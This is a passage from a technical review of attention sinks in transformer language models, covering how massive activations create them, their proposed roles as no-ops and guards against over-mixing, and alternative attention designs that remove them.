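The spike stays in the residual stream because each layer adds its output to the stream rather than replacing what is there. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that small networks without residual connections still develop massive activations in early layers, but that these mostly do not carry over into later ones. In ordinary models, the values that the middle layers add to the spiking coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike.

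Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the coordinates to their normal range. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Sun and colleagues found that the spike enters at block 4 and disappears at block 62. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, it enters at block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 remove it.

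One likely reason the network removes the spike is that training also scores the prediction at the first position. If the spike remained, the final normalisation would produce nearly the same vector for every first token, and the model would predict much the same second token after "The" as after "Dear". The token's embedding is still part of the sum, so subtracting the spike makes the embedding usable again.

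### Making a sink somewhere else

If the unmixed output is the cause, a later token with an unmixed output should also become a sink. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B by changing the mask so that the eleventh token could attend only to itself, leaving the mask for all other tokens unchanged. The eleventh token became a new sink, and the same happened in Llama 3 8B.

Their second test left the mask alone. In each layer, they computed the average value vector over many random tokens and then stretched the eleventh token's attention output away from that average:

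$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

where μ is the average value vector, *o* is the token's attention output and λ is the stretching factor. The larger they made λ, the more attention the token received, until it became the dominant sink. As a control, they multiplied the whole output by the same factor, which makes it longer without changing its direction. This produced no sink.

The control rules out length as the cause, and the simplified model of Peng and colleagues suggests a reason. The formula has one term for the shared direction and one for the part that differs between tokens. With α = 0.5, the terms are 0.25 and 0.75 at the first position, and 0.25 and 0.075 for a token that averages over ten positions. Multiplying the whole output changes both terms in proportion, but stretching the output away from the average enlarges only the second term. Stretching by a factor of about 3.2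 makes that term as large as it is at the first position.

The same arithmetic raises a problem for Peng and colleagues' claim that the first position's output also has a more consistent direction because nothing is mixed in. In their model, averaging preserves the shared direction and shrinks the differences between tokens, so an output averaged over ten positions has a cosine similarity of 0.88 to the shared direction, compared with 0.5 at the first position. The model therefore explains why the first output is unusual, but not why so many different first tokens activate the same neuron. The fixed map that Sun and colleagues describe could explain this if training has shaped it to do so.

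Li and colleagues also apply their account to repeated tokens. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, so repetition doesn't shrink the differences, and every copy can set off the spike as the first token does. This fits the earlier finding that in Llama models, the first position loses its sink when a text repeats a single token.

### Removing the BOS token

If a model's texts always start with a BOS token, the model could learn an embedding for that token that produces a sink. Peng and colleagues tested this by removing the BOS token, so that each text began with an ordinary token. They measured the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3, first over all layers and then over all but the first two.

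| Model | With BOS, all layers | Without BOS, all layers | Without BOS, from the third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 90.85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.14% | 89.78% | 96.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 95.35% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 1.92% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate from the third layer onward is 95.39% with the marker and 95.35% without it. The marker makes a difference only in the first two layers, and after that the position alone is enough to sustain the sink. In Mistral, the sink almost completely disappears without the marker.

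Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which limits each token to a fixed number of recent positions. In long training texts, most tokens couldn't attend to the first position, so in their view the model never learned to build a sink there without the BOS token. The released models also differ in many other ways, so the test can't isolate the window's effect. The small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with a BOS token at the start of every text also lost its sink without it, so consistent use of the token in training may also matter.

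Losing its sink did not visibly harm Mistral in this test. Its average prediction loss on short educational texts improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, while Llama 3.1 8B's worsened from 2.66 to 2.79.

Peng and colleagues also trained models with about 1 billion parameters from scratch. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with a BOS token and 10% without one. After 100 billion tokens, the rates were 77% and 80%. The BOS token made the sink form faster but wasn't necessary for it. Their explanation is that, with a BOS token, the model always learns the same prediction at the first position, namely how texts usually begin. Without one, it has to learn a different prediction for each opening token, which competes with forming the sink.

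### A different route in GPT-2

GPT-2 uses learned position vectors instead of rotary encoding. Its attention heads, unlike Llama's, also add a constant vector, called a bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a key is part of the attention score and is the same whichever token is attending. If this product is large for one key, every later token gives that key a higher score.

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that this part of the score is far larger for the first position than for any other. They traced the difference to the first position's learned vector. The first feed-forward block transforms that vector into one with very large values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, and the key matrices of most later heads map the result to a key aligned with the query bias.

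They tested the route on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. The table gives the average attention weight on the first position from tokens in the second half of each text, in layers 4 to 11 of the smallest GPT-2 model.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
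| Second position's vector used at the first position | 0.017 |
| Transformed vectors of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three huge coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

The third row is hard to reconcile with the idea that the causal mask plays the same role in every model. The first token still attended only to itself, so its attention output was as unmixed as before, yet the sink almost vanished. In GPT-2, the learned position vector serves the same function as the unmixed output in Llama. Other components must also contribute, because nearly half of the attention remained without the query bias.

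### No universal circuit

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces all attention sinks. Many models have strong sinks without a query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers with no feed-forward blocks or no position encoding. Sun and colleagues also provide evidence that the amplifier is not required. They replaced the feed-forward blocks in their 7-billion-parameter model with single linear layers in one version and with extra attention layers in another. The largest activations fell from 3,818 to 688 and 637, respectively, and built up over several layers instead of appearing at once, but 59% and 74% of heads still had a sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* reports that the first token's share also rises with depth in a model with no attention heads.

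In both GPT-2 and Llama, an early feed-forward block gives the first position a few huge coordinates, and the keys and queries of later heads turn those coordinates into high attention scores. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that a model without a query bias could get the same effect from a constant feature in its residual stream. But even this general description fails if a sink can form without a massive activation.

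Shi and colleagues treat the sink as a consequence of the massive activation. In Qwen3-4B, strong sinks appear in the layer after the jump, and they weaken when the researchers mask some of the first token's coordinates. Sun and colleagues trained models with different normalisation. With an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink only fell from 46% to 45%. With a function that limits each coordinate separately, the largest activation was only 153, and 61% of heads had a sink. Peng and colleagues also obtained strong sinks without very large activations, by reserving some coordinates for the first position. These results are compatible if a standard model relies on the massive activation but a model that can't easily produce one learns another way to mark the first position.

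Timing is a further difficulty, even in standard models. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) counted a sink as formed once at least half of a layer's heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over later positions. In Qwen3, this happened at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others, but the spike in activations came at layer 6 in both groups. The sink therefore formed before the spike for the 10 prompts, though some early sinks fade in later layers.

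Yang and Song examined how the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt vary together and found that this pattern changes two to three layers before a sink forms. They then altered the pattern after a layer had computed its attention and compared the effect with that of random alterations of the same size. The later sinks became slightly weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but stronger in OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

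## What the sink does, and whether it carries the opening's meaning

### Heads that do nothing

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head do nothing, which is the no-op that Clark and colleagues suggested for BERT. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.05, and spreads the other 5% over tokens whose value vectors have length 1. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.0475 and the others add at most 0.05 in total, so the output has length at most 0.0975. If the head put all its weight on one of the other tokens, its output would have length 1, about ten times as long.

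Barbero and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. One of its heads attends strongly to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the BOS token had the shortest, so the head writes a substantial vector just after an apostrophe and almost nothing at other positions.

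Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head "active" when it adds a lot to the residual stream and "dormant" when it adds little. They found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (counting from zero) is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends mostly to the first token. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions got much worse on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia text.

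To see how training produces such heads, they trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next character in made-up sequences. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities based on Shakespeare's text. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the ordinary predictions, and the single attention head learned the copying. The head attended to the preceding character at the three triggers and to the BOS token everywhere else.

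Guo and colleagues derive a feedback loop from this task. Where a head's output would make the prediction worse, training shifts attention weight to the token whose value vector does the least harm. As that token gains weight, its value vector affects the output more, so training shrinks the vector too. They saw both changes in OLMo-7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. Between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, the sink tokens' attention scores in one late layer exceeded the other tokens' scores by a growing margin, while the sink tokens' value vectors shrank.

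### Complications for the no-op account

If a head with a strong sink did nothing, removing it would not make the model worse. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tested this in Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes video, sound and text. They removed one head at a time and measured accuracy on questions that test whether the model reports sounds or objects that aren't there.

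| Head removed | Sink score | Overall change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +1.36% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.70% |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.76% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.68% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.91% |

Some of these heads were useful and others were harmful, and the sink score didn't separate the two groups. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's value vector has a function of its own. But the result also fits the active-dormant picture. The apostrophe head attends to the BOS token at nearly every position, so its average attention to that token would be high, but removing the head could still do damage at the few positions where it is active.

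They also point out that the sink's value vector, though small, still affects the head's output. Almost every token gives the sink a large weight, so the sink adds nearly the same short vector at every position. This works like a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

The direction of that constant may matter as well as its size. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the sink's value vectors tend to point against those of meaningful tokens. In the example above, a sink contribution of 0.0475 in exactly the opposite direction would reduce the other tokens' 0.05 to an output of 0.0025. A head's output could then be smaller than the length of the sink's value vector suggests. To test whether this opposition has a function, the researchers set the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They conclude that the sink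 keeps weak, scattered attention from adding noise.

### Over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks protect a deep network from over-mixing, which would explain why heads so often need to be inactive. Attention replaces a token's information with an average over several tokens, and repeated averaging makes tokens more and more alike.

A toy example shows how fast this can happen. Three tokens each hold a single number, and in each round every token's new number is the plain average of its own number and those of all earlier tokens.

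| Round | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.17 |

After one round the second and third tokens have the same number, and after three rounds the gap between the largest and smallest numbers has shrunk from 6 to 1.17. Theorists call the extreme case, in which all the vectors in a text become the same, rank collapse. If each token moved only a tenth of the way toward the average in each round, the numbers after three rounds would be 0, 5.14 and 2.97. A sink has a similar effect because it shrinks what each head adds to the stream.

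Barbero and colleagues make the argument precisely with a bound on sensitivity, which here means how much the vector at position *j* after the last layer can change when the input at an earlier position *i* changes slightly. Information can get from *i* to *j* along many paths. At each layer it either stays where it is, through the residual stream, or moves to a later position through an attention head. In this report's notation, the bound is

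$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{k_0=i,\,\dots,\,k_L=j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( \delta_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}} + \sum_h a^{(\ell,h)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}} \Big)$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *C* is a constant that limits how much any layer can magnify a change, and the outer sum runs over all paths. The term δ is 1 if the path stays in place at that layer and 0 if it moves. In words, the sensitivity can't exceed a constant times the sum over all paths of the product of the weights along each path.

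In a model with two layers of one head each, reading a BOS token and then two words A and B, information can move from A to B in either the second layer or the first. If each token spreads its attention evenly, the sum over these two paths is (1 + 1/2) × 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 + 1/3) = 0.94. If A and B each give 90% of their attention to the BOS token and B splits the rest equally between A and itself, the sum is 1.1 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.05 = 0.11. The sink therefore lowers the upper bound on A's influence on B by almost nine-tenths. The actual influence may be lower than the bound, and in a deep network *C* to the power *L* can be so large that the bound rules out very little.

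### Testing the over-mixing account

Barbero and colleagues therefore measured the spread directly. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B and recorded how much the vectors at all positions changed in each layer. More positions changed, and by larger amounts, when the BOS token was removed. This is what the account predicts, but Gemma normally gets a BOS token, so removing it disturbs the model in other ways too.

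The account also predicts stronger sinks where there is more mixing to limit, as in longer texts. Consistent with this, their small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks.

Deeper networks should also need stronger sinks. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 have 32, 80 and 126 layers, and their sink rates at the 0.8 threshold are 46%, 73% and 78% respectively. But the larger models also have wider vectors and more heads per layer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. The sink rate also rises much less between the second and third models than between the first and second.

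Without its usual BOS token, their small model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the model depended on its sink, but it is weaker evidence for the over-mixing explanation, because a model could depend on a fixed token for other reasons.

In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) proved that spreading attention more evenly doesn't always make tokens more alike. A head multiplies what it reads by learned matrices before adding it to the stream, and some matrices can make tokens less alike. In four trained models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, about half of the heads met a condition under which more even attention must make tokens more similar, and few met the condition for the opposite. When the researchers replaced the attention weights in Llama 3 8B with a uniform spread, the similarity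 between tokens rose considerably.

A head can also avoid mixing by attending to its own position. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of the heads in Gemma 7B and 0.6% of those in Llama 3.1 8B keep at least 40% of their attention on the current token. Over-mixing alone therefore can't explain why sinks are so much more common. They suggest that sinks are more common because they need smaller weights. In a simplified setting with *T* tokens after the BOS token, a measure of the size of the query and key weights grows with √(*T* + 1) for a sink and with *T* + 1 for attending to the current token, so with 255 tokens it is 16 times smaller for the sink. A head that attends to the current token also writes something to the residual stream. They prove that, under certain conditions, a head can output exactly zero only by attending fully to the BOS token.

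### Compressed middle layers

In many models, the vectors seem to lose much of their variety in the middle layers and regain it near the end, a pattern called a compression valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, traces both this pattern and the sink to the first token's massive activation.

They stack the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix and ask how much of the total squared length lies along a single direction. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector, *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the others line up with the first. They prove that

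$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where σ₁² is the squared length along the strongest direction. If the first token's vector has length 100 and the other 99 vectors have length 1, then *M* is 10,000 and *R* is 99. Even with α at zero, one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total.

They tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds at the BOS token. Their measure of the vectors' variety, an entropy that is zero when all the vectors lie along one line, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate, normally between 85% and 100% in the affected layers, fell to zero. In this model, the block's output at the BOS token therefore produces both the loss of variety and the sinks. However, the models that Sun and colleagues trained show that a network can also form sinks without a very large activation.

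Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a network into three phases. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, heads attend broadly and tokens exchange information. From there to about 85% of the depth, sinks hold back most of this exchange, which limits over-mixing. In the last layers, attention becomes more local.

In the example, the matrix would look compressed even if the 99 shorter vectors all pointed in different directions, because one enormous row dominates it. So the theorem doesn't imply that the model condenses the prompt and stores the result in the sink, though the word "compression" may suggest this.

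### What reaches the first position

Su and colleagues call a token a sink only if it receives high attention and carries little meaning. By that definition, a first token that carried the content of a system prompt wouldn't be a sink, so the definition leaves open whether such tokens exist.

The causal mask comes closer to settling whether the sink carries the opening's meaning, because it keeps the rest of the prompt out of the first token's vector. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, checked this with eight prompts in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, both of which add a BOS token. At every layer they measured, the first position's vector was identical across all eight prompts, while the second position's varied.

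They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about from the vector at a single position. Random guessing would score 25%. The probe scored 22% at positions in Qwen2.5 3B that drew up to 99% of a head's attention. Its best score in Mistral was 41.5%, at a position that drew less than 0.5% of the attention. The test is noisy because it used only 64 passages. The probe scored 34% at Mistral's BOS token, whose vector can't differ between topics, so only a score well above 25% is evidence that a vector carries the topic.

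Qwen2.5 is an exception because it doesn't add a BOS token to plain text, so the first token is an ordinary word that changes from one text to the next. Ruscio and colleagues gave it 300 prompts that differed only in the first token. In two heads that attended almost entirely to that token, its identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of each head's output. Some sink heads therefore pass on information, but only the identity of the first token. In a chat, the first token is normally a control token, so this signal is the same in every conversation.

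Other results from Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the constant signal helps a model keep track of position. Rotary encoding gives a head only the distances between tokens, yet attention scores also depend somewhat on where tokens are in the text. In Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers removed the causal mask, which causes part of this dependence, and then replaced the BOS embedding with a random token's. The remaining dependence fell by 40% among the first five positions.

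Two studies of other designs also suggest that a sink needs no content to work. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the numbers in the sink token's value vectors vary much less than those in other tokens' value vectors, and describes the sink as indifferent to meaning. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) adds a sink token to language models that refine a whole text at once, and finds that the token improves the models even when it is a vector of zeros. A vector of zeros can't convey anything about an opening, and neither could the line breaks that replaced the first words of a book in Xiao's experiment.

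### Catch, tag, release

A sink that forms later in the text can attend to everything before it, so the mask doesn't stop it from carrying content. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that such sinks label groups of tokens. They call the mechanism "catch, tag, release", after the way biologists track fish.

They illustrate it with a task in which a model has to average the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 4, 9, separator, 2, 6, the right answer is 4. In the first layer, the separator is a sink for every token after it, so 2 and 6 give it nearly all their attention (catch). Its value vector has a large number in a coordinate that the task doesn't otherwise use, and the head copies that number to both tokens (tag). The tokens keep their own numbers in the residual stream, along with the tag (release). In the second layer, the last token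 attends equally to the tagged tokens and averages 2 and 6, giving almost no weight to the untagged 4 and 9.

Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with two sinks in the same prompt. The head's outputs fell into two groups according to which sink each token attended to, and the grouping was still visible in layer 17. They also removed half of the model's weights with different compression methods and compared the resulting versions. Versions that had lost some of their sinks gained less from worked examples in the prompt, as expected if sinks help a model tell the examples apart. But the compression methods differ in other ways too, so this evidence is indirect.

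A tag can hold more than a group label. According to *Attention Sinks*, the later conference version of this work, probes could recover information from the tags, such as whether a statement was true. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that uses a model's attention patterns to detect false statements. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, which can add a lot to the stream, so there is also reason to doubt that every sink is a no-op.

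These findings contradict the no-op account only if all sinks do the same thing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op and bias accounts are right about the first token and that tagging describes sinks on later tokens. The conference version similarly describes the first token as independent of the prompt and punctuation marks as dependent on it. A period at the end of a system prompt's first sentence could therefore become a sink and carry some information from that sentence, although none of these experiments tested this with instructions.

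Sinks can also hold content in image encoders. These have no causal mask, so a sink can gather information from the whole picture. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) finds that sinks in these encoders receive attention from patches spread widely across the foreground or background, while ordinary patches receive it mainly from their neighbours. The sinks also have a marked effect on the model's output, which suggests that they may hold useful information.

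### Writing the prompt into the first token

If the causal mask keeps content out of the first token, lifting the mask for that token should let content in. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) did this in *BOS Summary*, using models that take images and text and two text-only models. In one layer, while the model was reading the prompt, they let the first token attend to every other prompt token. They left the mask otherwise unchanged.

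In the unmodified models, the first token's vector was almost the same for every input. After the attention mask was changed, first-token vectors from 500 inputs could be matched to the correct input up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by guessing. The first position can therefore hold a recognisable trace of the prompt, but it doesn't under the ordinary mask.

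The change usually helped the models. On a logical reasoning test, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 42.7% with a plain prompt to 46.3%. On a conversational question-answering test, however, the model's score fell from 51.6 to 48.7. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the questions, so the gains may not carry over to a fixed setting.

The timing of the change may matter too. Yoo and colleagues also lifted the mask for sink tokens, but only from the layer where the sink had already formed. The sink's outputs hardly changed, and accuracy rose by no more than 0.25 percentage points. The effect could be small because normalisation would shrink almost anything added to the vector once a massive activation dominates it.

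Adding content to the first token also made it a weaker sink. Attention to it fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger drop did not bring a larger gain in average score over the next-best method, which was 1.4 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Llama.

### Attention to the first token is not obedience

Suppose two chats begin with the same BOS token, but one system prompt instructs the model to answer in French and the other in German. The first position has the same vector in both chats at every layer, and therefore the same keys and values. The information that makes one reply French and the other German must come from other positions, such as those of the instruction. If a head gives 95% of its attention to the BOS token in both chats, that 95% carries no information about which language to use.

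The sink's weight can still vary with the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the sink in the middle layers of a small Pythia model was stronger for some prompts than for others. The first token was the same each time, so the difference came from the later tokens' queries and keys. A higher sink weight means the head is drawing less on the rest of the text at that point, including the system prompt.

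So heavy attention to the first token does not by itself show whether a model is following or ignoring its opening instruction. Other heads may be attending to the instruction directly, or to later positions that already carry its content.

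## Whether sinks are necessary, and designs that do without them

Nearly all the language models in the experiments so far have attention sinks, but whether they need them may depend on how their heads compute attention. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a model whose attention weights come from softmax can't do one simple task as well without sinks. Other researchers have changed how heads compute their weights or outputs, and their models predict text about as well as standard ones with hardly any sinks.

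### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo's task imitates heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which write something after a trigger and almost nothing elsewhere. Each text starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger at a random position. The first three coordinates of each token's vector mark it as the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other coordinates hold random content, except at the BOS token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the BOS token. Everywhere else it must output zero. For one content coordinate, a short text might look like this:

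| Token | Content | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 7 | 0 |
| Trigger | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 0 |

The main theorem is about a single layer with one softmax head. For any small numbers ε and δ, there is an error η such that every model whose worst error is at most η satisfies

$$a_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } i \text{ except the trigger}$$

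with probability at least 1 − δ over the random texts. A nearly perfect model must therefore give the BOS token nearly all of its attention everywhere except at the trigger.

The result for several layers is weaker. If the trigger is at the third position or later, at least one layer must have a sink of this strength for at least one ordinary token. The theorem doesn't identify which layer it is, and the other layers may have no sink.

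### How the proof works

Suppose a model's error never exceeds 0.001. The BOS token attends only to itself and its target output is zero, so its value vector (here including the output matrix) can be no longer than 0.001. Now suppose that ordinary tokens at the second position place 20% of their attention on themselves. Their target output is also zero, so their own contribution can be no longer than about 0.002. Their value vectors can then be no longer than about 0.01, so they can carry almost no content.

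At the trigger, however, the correct output depends on that content. Suppose two texts each consist of a BOS token, an ordinary token and the same trigger, and the ordinary tokens differ by 1 in a single content coordinate. The correct outputs then differ by 0.5. The BOS token and the ordinary token contribute almost nothing in either text, which leaves only the trigger's own value vector. Changing the weight on that vector moves the output along a single direction. With at least two content coordinates, at least one doesn't lie entirely along this direction. The model can't reproduce a difference in that coordinate, so its error is far larger than 0.001.

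To avoid this contradiction, ordinary tokens must get almost no weight wherever the output has to be zero. The weights add up to 1, so nearly all the weight goes to the BOS token. The argument uses only two properties of softmax: the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and adding another token never raises the weight of an existing one. The theorem therefore also covers any other kind of attention with these properties.

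### The same task without a sink

Ran-Milo also shows that the task itself doesn't require a sink. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A head can use it in place of softmax and divide by the number of tokens after the BOS token:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\text{ReLU}(q_i \cdot k_j)}{i-1}$$

Let the query be 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and let the key be 0 for the BOS token and 1 for all others. In the example, the trigger gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the tokens with contents 3, 7 and 2, so the output is 4. At every other position, the weights and the output are all zero. This head solves the task exactly and never attends to the BOS token.

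Small trained models behaved as the theorems predict. Ran-Milo trained them on texts of 16 tokens and examined 1,000 test texts with the trigger at position 8. The one-layer softmax model gave the BOS token nearly all its attention everywhere except at the trigger, and the ReLU model gave it almost none. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer had no sink, although other heads in the model had strong ones.

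None of this proves that a whole language model needs sinks. The theorems cover only attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward blocks or residual connections. In a full transformer, another head or a later block might cancel an unwanted output. The theorems also require the error to be extremely small, whereas a language model might tolerate some noise from a head that has nothing useful to add. At most, the theorems show that a softmax head needs a sink if it has to switch cleanly between copying content and writing nothing. Ran-Milo expects that penalizing such a head's attention to the BOS token would either make its "off" state less reliable or produce an equivalent sink elsewhere.

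### Weights that need not add up to 1

In small language models, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each weight then depends only on its own score:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

When sigmoid attention weights are not divided by their sum, they are all close to zero if every score is very negative. Another version was trained with the weights divided by their sum, to test whether the sigmoid or the missing division mattered.

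| Weights | Add up to 1 | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid divided by its sum | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The sink returned when Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid attention weights by their sum, so the requirement that the weights sum to one was responsible. At 1 billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with undivided sigmoid weights, which they rescaled only when measuring the sink rate. The model with undivided weights had no massive activations, and its loss was slightly worse than the softmax model's, at 3.10 compared with 3.07.

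Another experiment kept softmax but gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, and the model's loss was 3.72. Gu and colleagues then gave the extra key a fixed value vector with a length of 20, so that attending to it added to the head's output. Only 1.5% of heads had a sink on this key, and 26% had one on the first token. Sinks formed at whichever position let a head add little to the residual stream.

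### A learned number in the denominator

A simpler version of the extra key is a single learned number for each head. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which allows a head to attend to no tokens at all. DeepSeek (2026) uses the same device in DeepSeek-V4 and gives the formula. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the usual score and *z* is the head's learned number,

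$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(z) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Suppose four tokens all have a score of 0. With ordinary softmax, each gets a weight of 25%. If the denominator also includes the exponential of *z*, and *z* is 3, the denominator is 20.09 + 4 = 24.09, so each token gets about 4% and the four together get 17%. The other 83% goes to no token and adds nothing to the output. If one token's score rises to 6, its exponential is 403 and it gets about 95% of the weight, so the head can still respond strongly to a good match.

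The weights now depend on the actual values of the scores, not only on the differences between them. With *z* at 3, lowering all four scores by ten would reduce each weight to about two millionths. The weights no longer have to add up to any fixed minimum, so Ran-Milo's theorem doesn't apply.

The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads and therefore 2,304 of these learned numbers, a negligible addition to its 117 billion parameters. The numbers are also useful because they are available at every position, even though both companies restrict which tokens a position can attend to. In gpt-oss, alternate layers limit attention to a window of 128 tokens, so in those layers most positions in a long text can't attend to the first token. DeepSeek-V4 merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens into blocks. Beyond a window of recent tokens, a position can attend only to these blocks, so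 the first token is available only as part of one.

But this design doesn't always remove the sink from the first token. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, trained models of 340 million parameters for 10,000 steps with different kinds of attention. The sink rate was 34.89% with ordinary softmax, 16.36% with a constant 1 added to the denominator, and 8.78% with a learned term *z*, as in gpt-oss. The constant 1 is equivalent to fixing *z* at zero. The released gpt-oss model that Yang and Song examined also had sinks on the first token. One possible reason is that *z* is the same for every query, whereas the first token's score depends on the query, so a sink there gives the head finer control.

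### Softpick

Zuhri and colleagues designed their own replacement for softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\text{ReLU}(e^{s_{ij}} - 1)}{\sum_{m \le i} \lvert e^{s_{im}} - 1 \rvert}$$

A token with a negative score gets no weight, but its score still counts in the denominator. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, the terms before ReLU are 6.39, 0 and −0.63. The denominator is 7.02, so the weights are 0.91, 0 and 0. If all the scores are negative, all the weights are zero.

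Models trained with Softpick had a sink rate of 0% at both sizes tested. They did about as well as softmax models at 340 million parameters but worse at 1.8 billion, where their accuracy was 68.6% versus 72.7% for softmax on a set of easy science questions, and 43.5% versus 49.4% on predicting the last word of a passage. Zuhri and colleagues used the same training settings for both functions, so better settings might narrow the gap.

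Zuhri and colleagues also tried a version in which negative scores don't count in the denominator. The weights then add up to 1 if any score is positive and are all zero otherwise. Even so, 25.6% of heads had a sink in the short training runs. A head can therefore learn to use a sink even when it can output zero without one. They suspect that heads in this version get stuck at zero output because negative scores receive almost no training signal.

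### A gate on each head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and put a gate after it. The head computes its weighted sum *o*ᵢ as usual, and the model multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$o'_i = o_i \odot \text{sigmoid}(W_g h_i)$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the normalised vector at the current position, *W*_g is a learned matrix and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If a head's output in one coordinate is 2.26 and the gate is 0.05, only 0.11 reaches the next step. The attention weights still add up to 1, but the head can now keep its output small without attending to a token with a short value vector.

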